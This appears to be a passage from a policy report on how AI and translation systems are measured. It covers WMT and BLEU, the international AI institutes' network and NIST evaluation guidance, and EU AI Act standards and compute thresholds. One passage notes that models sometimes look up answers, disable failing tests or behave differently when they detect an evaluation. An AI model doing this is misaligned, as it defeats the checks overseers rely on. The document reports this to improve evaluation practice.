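DARPA relied mostly on human judgement for its formal decisions and on the simple formula internally. One would expect the reverse if it had chosen metrics for how easy they were to defend. One reason may be that its contractors had more to lose from a metric that misjudged their systems than from one that required a human editor.

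### Twenty years of comparisons at WMT

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) began as a workshop in 2006 and has compared translation systems every year since. It bases its official rankings on human judgement, so BLEU never became its official metric. Its organisers have changed how they collect those judgements several times. After 2007 they replaced five-point scales with direct comparisons between translations, partly because raters agreed with one another more often, and they later moved to scores from 0 to 100.

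Since 2008 WMT has also tested automatic metrics submitted by researchers, checking which agree best with the human results. By the early 2020s the best were neural networks trained on past human ratings, such as COMET, and the organisers titled their 2022 findings "Stop Using BLEU".

In 2025 the conference evaluated 60 translation systems, which people ranked for 16 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). For 14 of these pairs, raters marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. For the other two, professional translators also classified the errors, and a formula calculated the score, generally deducting one point for a minor error and five for a major one. A rater could mark "no report" as a major error and leave "the report" unmarked, but neither BLEU nor word error rate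 can reflect that difference.

People couldn't rate every system, so the organisers used automatic scores, but not BLEU, to select about 18 for each language pair. For most pairs they combined five scores, two from large language models used as judges and three from trained metrics. Nobody had established that those metrics were reliable for Bhojpuri and Maasai, the languages with the least data, so for these the organisers used chrF++, a relative of BLEU that counts matching sequences of characters and words.

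The automatic scores predicted the winner poorly. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the ranking might favour systems that use automatic metrics to choose among several candidate translations. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first on the automatic scores in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters.

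BLEU did better in the same year's comparison of metrics than the call to abandon it would suggest. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured how often each metric agreed with people about which of two systems was better, taking into account how certain the difference was. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.849, BLEU 0.770 and the 2022 version of COMET 0.709. A metric given only the original text, and so unable to judge the translations, scored 0.509. BLEU scored higher than GPT-4.1 at judging individual passages, 0.543 to 0.489.

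Part of this result may be due to the test texts, which were longer and harder than in earlier years and covered a wider variety of languages. Some translation systems had also been tuned to do well on automatic metrics. On systems selected to reduce that problem, COMET rose to 0.770 and BLEU stayed almost the same at 0.769. Lavie and colleagues say that the success of the simpler metrics needs further analysis, so one year's figures are a weak reason to bring BLEU back.

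Machine translation's most important ranking still relies on human ratings, which BLEU was supposed to make unnecessary. For the November 2026 conference, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate all the systems except obvious outliers, without an automatic preselection. Raters would use contrastive error span annotation, which *Contrastive ESA* (2026) presents as a way for people to evaluate several translations at once. WMT also planned to rank automatic metrics by how well they correlated with these human scores. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a findings paper subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

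### How long BLEU lasted

DARPA took about a year to make BLEU official and replaced it in its next major programme about three years later. Researchers have been much slower to move away from it. Benjamin Marie and colleagues reviewed 769 machine translation papers published from 2010 to 2020. Nearly all reported BLEU, and about three quarters used no other metric, although researchers proposed more than 100 alternatives in that decade. The WMT organisers called on researchers to stop using BLEU sixteen years after the 2006 critique, but researchers still calculate it as a baseline.

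Part of the delay in replacing BLEU looks like path dependence, since the software was free and authors needed a BLEU score to compare their work with older papers. DARPA was less tied to older metrics because it could set new rules whenever it started a programme. The delay was also partly due to the lack of a clearly better alternative until trained metrics improved towards the end of the 2010s. Before then, a researcher who gave up BLEU would have lost comparability for a modest gain in validity.

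### What language-model testing kept

Developers of language models adopted much of this system. They use fixed test sets, score the answers automatically and rank models by the results. But they have usually worked without a neutral organiser to keep the test data and do the scoring. A developer can often download a benchmark, choose the prompts, run its own model and publish the score. Reuel and colleagues found that a second party rarely publishes a result for the same model and benchmark.

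Without such an organiser, two scores on the same benchmark may come from different protocols, a problem NIST's shared tests were meant to prevent. Public test items can also end up in a model's training data, which is one of several ways a fixed test loses its value. WMT reduces this risk by building new test sets each year. For 2025 it used news articles from that February and had people translate them for the test. NIST also later forbade participants to advertise their rank, whereas AI companies routinely put benchmark rankings in their product announcements.

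The difference is largely leverage. DARPA was paying most of the early teams, so it could require them to take NIST's test. Today the largest AI developers pay for their own research, and NIST's 2026 guidance on automated benchmarks is voluntary. A public institute that wanted to restore the old arrangement would need developers' consent, a law, or enough purchasing power to insist on it.

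## What the public AI institutes have agreed to measure

The public institutes that test AI models today have little of the power that DARPA had over its contractors. They have tried to agree on a common way of testing and hope that outside evaluators will adopt it voluntarily. They do this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

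### Dropping "safety" from the name

The United States hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when the Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In their founding mission statement, the members said they wanted a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and of ways to reduce them. They adopted the present name in December 2025.

The official reason for the name change is a shift in focus. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates the Network, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the members have concentrated on the science of evaluation because people need shared ways to understand AI systems. It doesn't say why the word "safety" no longer fit.

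Two leading members had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the United States replaced its own with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Outside observers took these changes as signs that both governments now cared more about national security and economic growth than about the wider harms of AI. The Network's new name fits that interpretation, and so does the American account of the Network's purpose. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to advance practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

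What the members have agreed to test is better evidence of whether their work has changed than the new name is. A test of a model's ability to plan a cyberattack is the same test whether its sponsors call it safety or measurement.

### What they agreed on, and what they left open

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight areas of consensus in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, make their methods repeatable, and choose whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, quantify the uncertainty, report each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and consider how a system behaves in different languages and cultures. Few evaluators would object to any of this, which probably made it easier for ten governments to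 agree.

The questions they left open have more to do with choosing a metric than the points they agreed on. One was whether evaluators should use a risk model, a theory of how the property they measure could lead to real harm. Others were what to prioritise on a limited budget, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

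AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members had published answers by July. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for as much transparency as possible, except about material such as chemical-weapons questions and successful jailbreaks. France's advised evaluators to work out which results would change a decision, start with light tests, and run deeper ones only if those find something.

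None of the three papers was about risk models. A regulator will need a risk model before it can set a threshold, because it has to explain why harm becomes more likely above one score than above another.

### The scope of the July document

The Network finished its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, who test models built by other organisations. It covers automated evaluations, mostly of capability, that use existing tests. The tests may be multiple-choice questions or open-ended tasks, which a second language model often grades. The table lists the kinds of evaluation the Network included and those it left out.

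| Kind of evaluation | What it asks | In the July document? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | Can the model do the task? | Yes |
| Safeguard testing | Can someone get past the model's defences? | No, even when automated |
| Agentic evaluations | Can the model use tools and complete long tasks? | No, though many of the practices apply |
| Propensity evaluations | How likely is the model to behave in a certain way? | No |
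| Expert assessment | Does a specialist judge the work to be of professional standard? | No |
| Uplift studies | Do people do better with the model than with, say, an internet search? | No |

The document also leaves out emerging "open-world" evaluations, the design of new tests, and the interpretation of results. The Network may cover the missing kinds of evaluation in later publications.

The first joint guidance from what used to be a network of safety institutes would cover neither of the rival metrics in the earlier committee example. The attack success rate belongs to safeguard testing, and the violation rate, like China's qualified rate, measures how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. The guidance therefore includes little about the scores that people most often call safety scores. Capability tests can still matter for safety, since a model that can't write a working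 exploit is less dangerous without safeguards.

### Building on an American draft

Much of the July document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations that NIST released on 30 January 2026. The draft has three parts, which cover defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it for third-party evaluators and for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI.

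The two main parts of the Network's document have almost the same headings as the first two parts of NIST's. It has no equivalent of the third part, although it includes some advice on uncertainty and record-keeping. The Network bases its three principles of test design (comparability, external validity and cost control) on NIST AI 800-2 and refers readers to that document about ten times. Other members contributed too. Much of the advice on getting the best performance out of a model comes from AISI, and several passages refer to a Singaporean guide on testing applications.

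In July the Network still cited NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version since, so it could still change practices that the international guidance already relies on. If it does, the public may find it hard to learn why, because NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments it received by the 31 March deadline.

A separate report, NIST AI 800-3, keeps benchmarks but borrows from psychometrics to analyse the results. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, which, like item-response theory, can treat the chance of a correct answer as depending on both the AI system and the question. NIST tried this method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

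### The same method, different scores

NIST AI 800-2 and the Network's document give evaluators guidance on how to make choices and what to record about them. Neither sets a benchmark that every model must take or a score it must reach.

The Network wants the scoring rules to be the same for every model in a comparison, but evaluators may adjust the prompts to suit each model if they want to find out the best it can do. They should do this on separate questions, so that they don't tune the model to the final test. As a starting point, the Network suggests setting aside two to five questions for initial experiments, using 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the reported result.

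Tuning on separate questions protects validity but makes the final result less precise. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 50 of them for the final run. If the model gets 70 percent right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. With all 200 questions it would have been 3.2. The Network adds that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

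Evaluators also choose how to combine repeated attempts. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt, and it makes five independent attempts, three common rules give very different results:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 30% |
| Count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds | 83% |
| Count a task as solved if most attempts succeed | 16% |

The Network tells evaluators to choose the rule that fits what they want to measure and to report which one they used. Someone worried about an attacker who will keep trying indefinitely might use the second rule, while a company that wants a dependable assistant might prefer the third. Two institutes could follow the guidance carefully and still publish 83 and 16 percent for the same model. Readers could at least see why the figures differ, which they often can't with the benchmark results developers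 publish today.

The guidance helps most with errors that don't show up in a headline score. Models sometimes find the answers online, disable a test they are failing, or behave differently when they detect signs of an evaluation. The Network therefore asks evaluators to keep full records of inputs and outputs, read samples of them, and investigate large differences from other published results. A regulator could require these practices without deciding how safe a model has to be.

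### Testing together

The members have also run joint tests. The first, a pilot in November 2024, was led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it was given, and how well it performed in several languages. They were more interested in finding problems with the methods than in grading the model.

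The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards. The participants, led by Singapore, put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two openly available models in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both a language model and human annotators judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge both varied with the language and the type of harm.

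Differences in safeguards between languages are harder to interpret when the judge's accuracy also varies by language. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 10 percent of prompts in both English and Telugu. If the judge catches 95 percent of the unsafe answers in English but only 70 percent in Telugu, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe answers in each, the measured unsafe rates are 11.3 percent in English and 8.8 percent in Telugu. The model then looks safer in Telugu only because the judge misses more unsafe answers there.

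Human annotators don't entirely solve the problem, because each language needs different annotators, who may interpret the guidelines differently. A literal translation may also turn a dangerous request into an odd one. The participants concluded that they needed translations adapted to local culture, better-tested instructions for the automated judge, and clearer guidelines for annotators.

The exercise is therefore better evidence of what makes results hard to reproduce than of how well the institutes reproduce one another's results. To measure the latter, two or more institutes would have to score the same answers in the same language independently, as the laboratories did in the toxicity trial by Schlede and colleagues.

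In the third exercise, in 2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. They again focused on methodological problems, because testing agents was so new.

The July document makes little use of the work on languages. Members had agreed in February that evaluations should consider languages and cultures, but the document includes no specific practice for this. It does tell evaluators to check an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample. An evaluator working in ten languages would need a sample in each, because a judge that is accurate on average could still be poor in one.

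### Partly shared vocabularies

The institutes also use some of the same words differently. The Network calls a set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole activity of testing a model a "testing run". It notes that others call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and the whole activity an "evaluation". If two institutes each report one evaluation of a model, one may have run a single set of tasks and the other a dozen sets.

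The Network uses the term "capability elicitation" for adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's abilities, while NIST calls this "performance optimisation". "Elicitation" suggests finding an ability the model already has, whereas a reader could take "optimisation" to mean improving the product or inflating its score. NIST evidently saw the problem, because it asked commenters which terms the field should standardise.

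American terminology has since diverged further. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in two years. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a reader abroad could easily assume that a NIST document about SI covers only such systems, when it may apply to an ordinary chatbot.

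### Why they began with automated tests

The institutes may have chosen automated testing because it was the most mature method. This explanation fits their treatment of agents, since members had found in their own joint exercise that methods for testing agents were unsettled, and the Network says that such testing raises additional questions of method. But NIST described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. The clinical-trial design behind uplift studies is also much older than language models, although few researchers have applied it to AI.

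Another explanation is that limited resources and NIST's history determined the choice. The institutes give mostly practical reasons. NIST recommends benchmarks as a common instrument, particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The Network says that automated tests are easy to scale, apply the same scoring to different models and will probably be among the first that new evaluators run, but it doesn't claim that they are the most valid tests.

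NIST began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of AI systems, typically measuring accuracy and robustness. It still sets up shared tests like those it ran for DARPA. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes one from July 2026 that scores models on hidden data with common metrics, starting with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

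The published record shows signs of NIST's influence. AISI presented the February consensus as covering AI evaluations in general, while NIST announced it as a consensus on "Practices for Automated Evaluations". The July document has NIST's narrower subject. NIST also said that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including NIST AI 800-2, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government agency has good reason to advertise its influence abroad. AISI coordinated the Network in 2026 and had said it would lead the work on the guidance, so the British may have preferred automated tests too.

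NIST's history hasn't limited it to benchmarks either. NIST (2026) proposed its customisable TEVV-Athlon framework in August, and on 24 November it invited comments on a draft about uplift, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). We would expect this order, with benchmarks in January and uplift in November, if cost mattered most, but also if NIST began with the method it understood best.

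The Network warns that automation favours what a machine can score, so evaluators may measure a convenient proxy instead of the property they care about. This warning also applies to the Network's own starting point. The Network advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether automated grading suits their objective, and to use automated tests as a baseline or for screening, alongside periodic human review.

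A recent American test shows how a question set can come to stand for something harder to measure. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. On questions that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. Accuracy on expert questions is at most indirect evidence of such uplift, as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues suggests.

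The Network left out automated refusal tests, which check whether a model declines harmful requests. Neither cost nor immaturity explains the omission, since the tests are cheap to run, evaluators have used them for years, and the members had tested safeguards together in ten languages. The Network acknowledges that such tests can be automated but gives no specific reason for excluding them. Politics may be part of the explanation, because an institute has to decide what a model ought to refuse before it can score a refusal. Ten governments are unlikely to agree on that for political speech or intellectual property, though they can much more easily agree on whether a model has solved a chemistry problem.

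On the present evidence, practicality explains the choice better than maturity does, and NIST's draft strongly influenced the form of the guidance. Unpublished early outlines of the July document and minutes from San Diego would show whether the members compared several methods or started from NIST's. If they did compare methods, their notes might show whether they ranked them by reliability or by how practical they were for a new evaluator. The comments on NIST AI 800-2 would also help, because NIST asked when benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation.

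The Network's members plan to pay particular attention to AI agents, which are more expensive to test than chatbots and raise more unsolved problems of method. If their next guidance covers agents but still leaves out refusal tests, that will be some further evidence for the political explanation.

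## The European Union: management rules first, test metrics later

The guidance that the public institutes publish is voluntary. European product law can give a technical standard legal effect without making it compulsory, and the EU is using this method for AI. The first AI standard produced this way gained legal effect in October 2026. It specifies how companies should organise their work but sets no score that a product must reach.

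### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and AI that controls safety functions in lifts. These systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, but the Act doesn't define that level.

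The European Commission described the next steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, drafts the standards, and the national standards bodies vote on them. The Commission then checks the result against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard gain the presumption of conformity. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show in another way that it meets the law.

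The Commission can't write the technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers and explain what the law requires. Its main power is to refuse to cite a standard. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission assesses the AI standards with a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Tests must be reproducible and allow compliance to be verified objectively, which is close to what the American court demanded of NHTSA's crash-test dummy. Requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. These criteria favour product metrics over management rules. However, the first standard that JTC 21 finished was for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk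 systems to run a quality management system.

### A quality system without a score

JTC 21 could have saved a good deal of work by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's. ISO's management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty, often on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If recruitment software wrongly rejects older applicants, the Act covers the harm to them, whereas a company managing risks to its own objectives might worry mainly about lawsuits. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for companies to consider how their systems affect individuals, but it wasn't designed around the duties in the Act.

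BSI (2026), the British national standards body, compared Article 17 with two international standards in slides for a webinar:

| What Article 17 requires | ISO 9001, for quality management in general | ISO/IEC 42001, for managing AI |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design and testing of each AI system | General rules for making products | Rules for processes, with controls the company can select |
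| Data management | Nothing | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Nothing |

BSI sells standards and certification, so it has a commercial interest in presenting a new standard as necessary. But some of the gaps are hard to dispute, because neither international standard was written to meet a European duty to report incidents.

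JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286. The public enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. The formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to a later entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also gives June as the month of approval, but Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the adoption to 12 July. CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by the end of July. The Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it gained its legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was nearly three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

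The standard covers organisations of any size that provide AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it isn't specific to any sector. The standard turns the duties in the table's first column into processes that an auditor can check. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants needs a procedure for testing the software before, during and after development, people responsible for carrying it out, and records of the results. It also needs a way to learn about failures after the sale and report the serious ones.

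If one company allows its software to reject 5 percent of qualified applicants by mistake and another with an equally good management system allows 15 percent, an auditor might find that both follow their procedures perfectly. Following EN 18286 wouldn't settle whether either error rate is acceptable. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. Each company still has to meet the Act's separate requirement for accuracy.

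This division of the law is the simplest reason why EN 18286 contains no safety score. Another is that the standard covers products as different as recruitment software and a lift's safety controls, which don't make the same kinds of error, so no single error rate could apply to both. A third possible reason is that a management standard is easier to agree on, because companies already know the format from ISO 9001 and no product can fail the standard because of its test results. The order in which JTC 21 finished its work is consistent with this explanation, but the accuracy standard may simply have required more technical work.

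The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes JTC 21's standards as focused on procedure and documentation. It suggests that a benchmarking institute could take up the questions that the committee avoids or answers inadequately. It also suggests that the Commission use its power to write "common specifications", official technical rules that can replace missing or inadequate standards. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

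### Waiting for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

JTC 21 is also working on standards for risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in the committee, wrote in *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (October 2026) that it expected the remaining standards by early 2027. EN 18286 was then still the only standard the Commission had cited.

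Even a finished accuracy standard may not set a pass mark. The AI Act requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A standard could support both provisions by explaining how to choose, calculate and report a metric, without setting a minimum such as 95 percent. Buyers would then know how a supplier had obtained its figure, but they could compare two suppliers only if both had used the same metric and comparable test data.

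Some of the drafting concerns measurement. As part of JTC 21's work on computer vision, WITNESS has proposed definitions and evaluation methods for watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI-generated images. Suppose detectors find a watermark in 99 percent of new images but in only 60 percent of cropped and compressed ones. Whether the watermark meets a 90 percent requirement would depend on whether the test includes the edited images. A committee could list typical edits to include in the test, but it would have to update the list as editing tools change.

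The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

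Legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying the duties to the publication of the standards, which reduces the incentive to stall. If the duties began only once the standards were ready, a company could delay them by prolonging the committee's work. With a fixed date, if the standards are late, the company has the same duties but less guidance on how to meet them.

The new timetable is still tight. EN 18286 was cited about 11 weeks after it was published. If CEN and CENELEC published the accuracy standard at the end of March 2027 and citation took the same time, the standard would gain legal effect in mid-June, less than six months before the duties of recruitment software providers begin. Providers could start work from the published text, or even from a draft, but they would risk preparing for a version that the Commission later rejected.

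### The shortcut of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed up the work before the law changed. Their technical boards, which supervise the committees, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted measures meant to make the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two departures from the usual procedure. First, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish the six most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". Second, CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft without a formal vote if its public enquiry had a positive outcome.

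CEN and CENELEC argued that they had to balance inclusiveness and consensus against timely delivery. At the time, companies expected their first high-risk duties in August 2026 and had no harmonised standards to follow. The drafting group would only consolidate existing work, every national body could still respond to the enquiry, and the measures were exceptional and temporary. Intervention also has theoretical support, since Farrell and Simcoe found that a neutral participant who breaks deadlocks can improve on a long contest.

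But experts already active in a committee are unlikely to be neutral. The usual procedure lets a whole working group argue over a text while it is being drafted, which is when definitions and scope can exclude a rival metric. A group that sees the text only when it is nearly finished has less chance to change it. The second shortcut, skipping the formal vote, also weakens the enquiry, because CEN and CENELEC leave the comments from it for the next version of the standard. If a laboratory found that a robustness test gave different results on identical systems, the first version could still contain that fault. The Commission could refuse to cite that version, but this would lose some of the time the shortcut had saved.

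EN 18286 seems to have gone through the full procedure, because the catalogue records a formal vote. The effect of the new measures on the other standards is less clear. WITNESS expects those standards in early 2027, later than the boards' target, but nobody can say how late they would have been without the measures.

The Europeans also disagreed with the international bodies ISO and IEC, which declined to develop two of the AI standards in parallel with CEN and CENELEC. The argument for refusing is that an international standard has to suit countries that have no AI Act. Members in Japan or Brazil have little reason to accept a text just because a European law sets a deadline for it, and ISO's rules entitle them to time to comment and a serious attempt to resolve their objections.

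The argument for a separate European standard is that an international one may not meet the Act's legal requirements, as the Commission had found with ISO/IEC 42001. A standard that fits the Act closely gives companies more certainty in Europe, and waiting for worldwide consensus could leave them without a standard when their duties begin. Companies that sell in several regions would bear much of the cost of separate standards. If the European and international standards defined robustness differently, such a company might have to test the same system twice and publish two results that customers couldn't compare.

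### Who sits in JTC 21

The shortcut gave more influence to a few experts, and the public can't easily find out who the experts in JTC 21 work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in August 2025 that it had no documents showing the affiliations and didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

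Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who sent the Commission detailed questions in September 2025. The complaint relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large companies dominate the work on standards. It concludes that the Commission should publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

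In its reply, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the right of access doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, saying they would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise.

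Anjinho accepted that the reply had clarified the Commission's role. However, in a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open. On 27 November she asked the Commission to ensure that the bodies' work on AI is more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She has to work through the Commission because her office supervises EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations.

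The evidence on who takes part is contradictory. A task group within JTC 21 sent the experts a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. WITNESS, whose staff have taken part as British experts since March 2026, says that the great majority of people in the meetings are company representatives and that civil society is "barely there".

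Both statements could be accurate. Some groups may have answered the questionnaire at a higher rate than others. For example, if 30 of a committee's 100 industry experts replied, and 40 of its 50 other experts did, 57 percent of the replies would come from outside industry, although only a third of the experts do. The "independents" may also include consultants with corporate clients, which is one reason the complainant wants them to disclose whom they represent. A count of registered experts doesn't show who attends meetings or writes the text. WITNESS has first-hand experience, but it is a campaigning organisation and gives no figures.

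Attendance records give only limited information about who takes part. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. It lists consumer, trade-union and small-business organisations and several non-profits among those present, but doesn't say how many people each sent or how many came from large companies.

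Public money and formal positions give these organisations some influence. The EU provides about €4.2 million a year to four bodies that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standardisation, which must cover all their standards work, not just AI. The small-business body leads the working group that drafted EN 18286 and is responsible for the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. Small companies may disagree with large ones about the cost of testing, but both would probably prefer a metric that is cheap to apply.

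Publishing experts' affiliations would help outsiders decide which objections to check. If an expert called a robustness test too noisy, a reader who knew the expert's employer could look up how that company's products had performed on the test.

### A compute threshold for general-purpose models

The quality standard and the postponement concern high-risk systems. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. But the Act identifies the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them.

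A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A common estimate of the computation C in the main stage of training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program calculates how to adjust the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

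6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

operations, which is well over the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the public institutes used for their first joint test, is about this size. A model with 70 billion parameters needs only 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the same text and stays below the threshold. It would cross the line at about 24 trillion tokens.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a common way to save computation, N in the formula counts only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time needs about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations for 15 trillion tokens, far fewer than its total size suggests. The legal total can be larger than the formula's result, because the Act also counts computation for later training and for generating artificial training data.

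Lawmakers wanted a number that developers would know before releasing a model. The Act's preamble explains that training requires considerable planning and that providers reserve computing power in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A capability test can't give such early notice because it requires a trained model. Computation is also inexpensive to estimate, and two engineers with the same records should get similar totals. This makes it easy to reproduce and defend as a metric, but it is a much weaker measure of danger.

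Critics focus on that last weakness. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. The problem grows as training methods improve. If developers needed half as much computation each year to reach the same ability, a model that required 10²⁵ operations at first would require only 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later, far below the threshold. The measure also excludes computation after release, although many models solve harder problems when they run for longer before answering.

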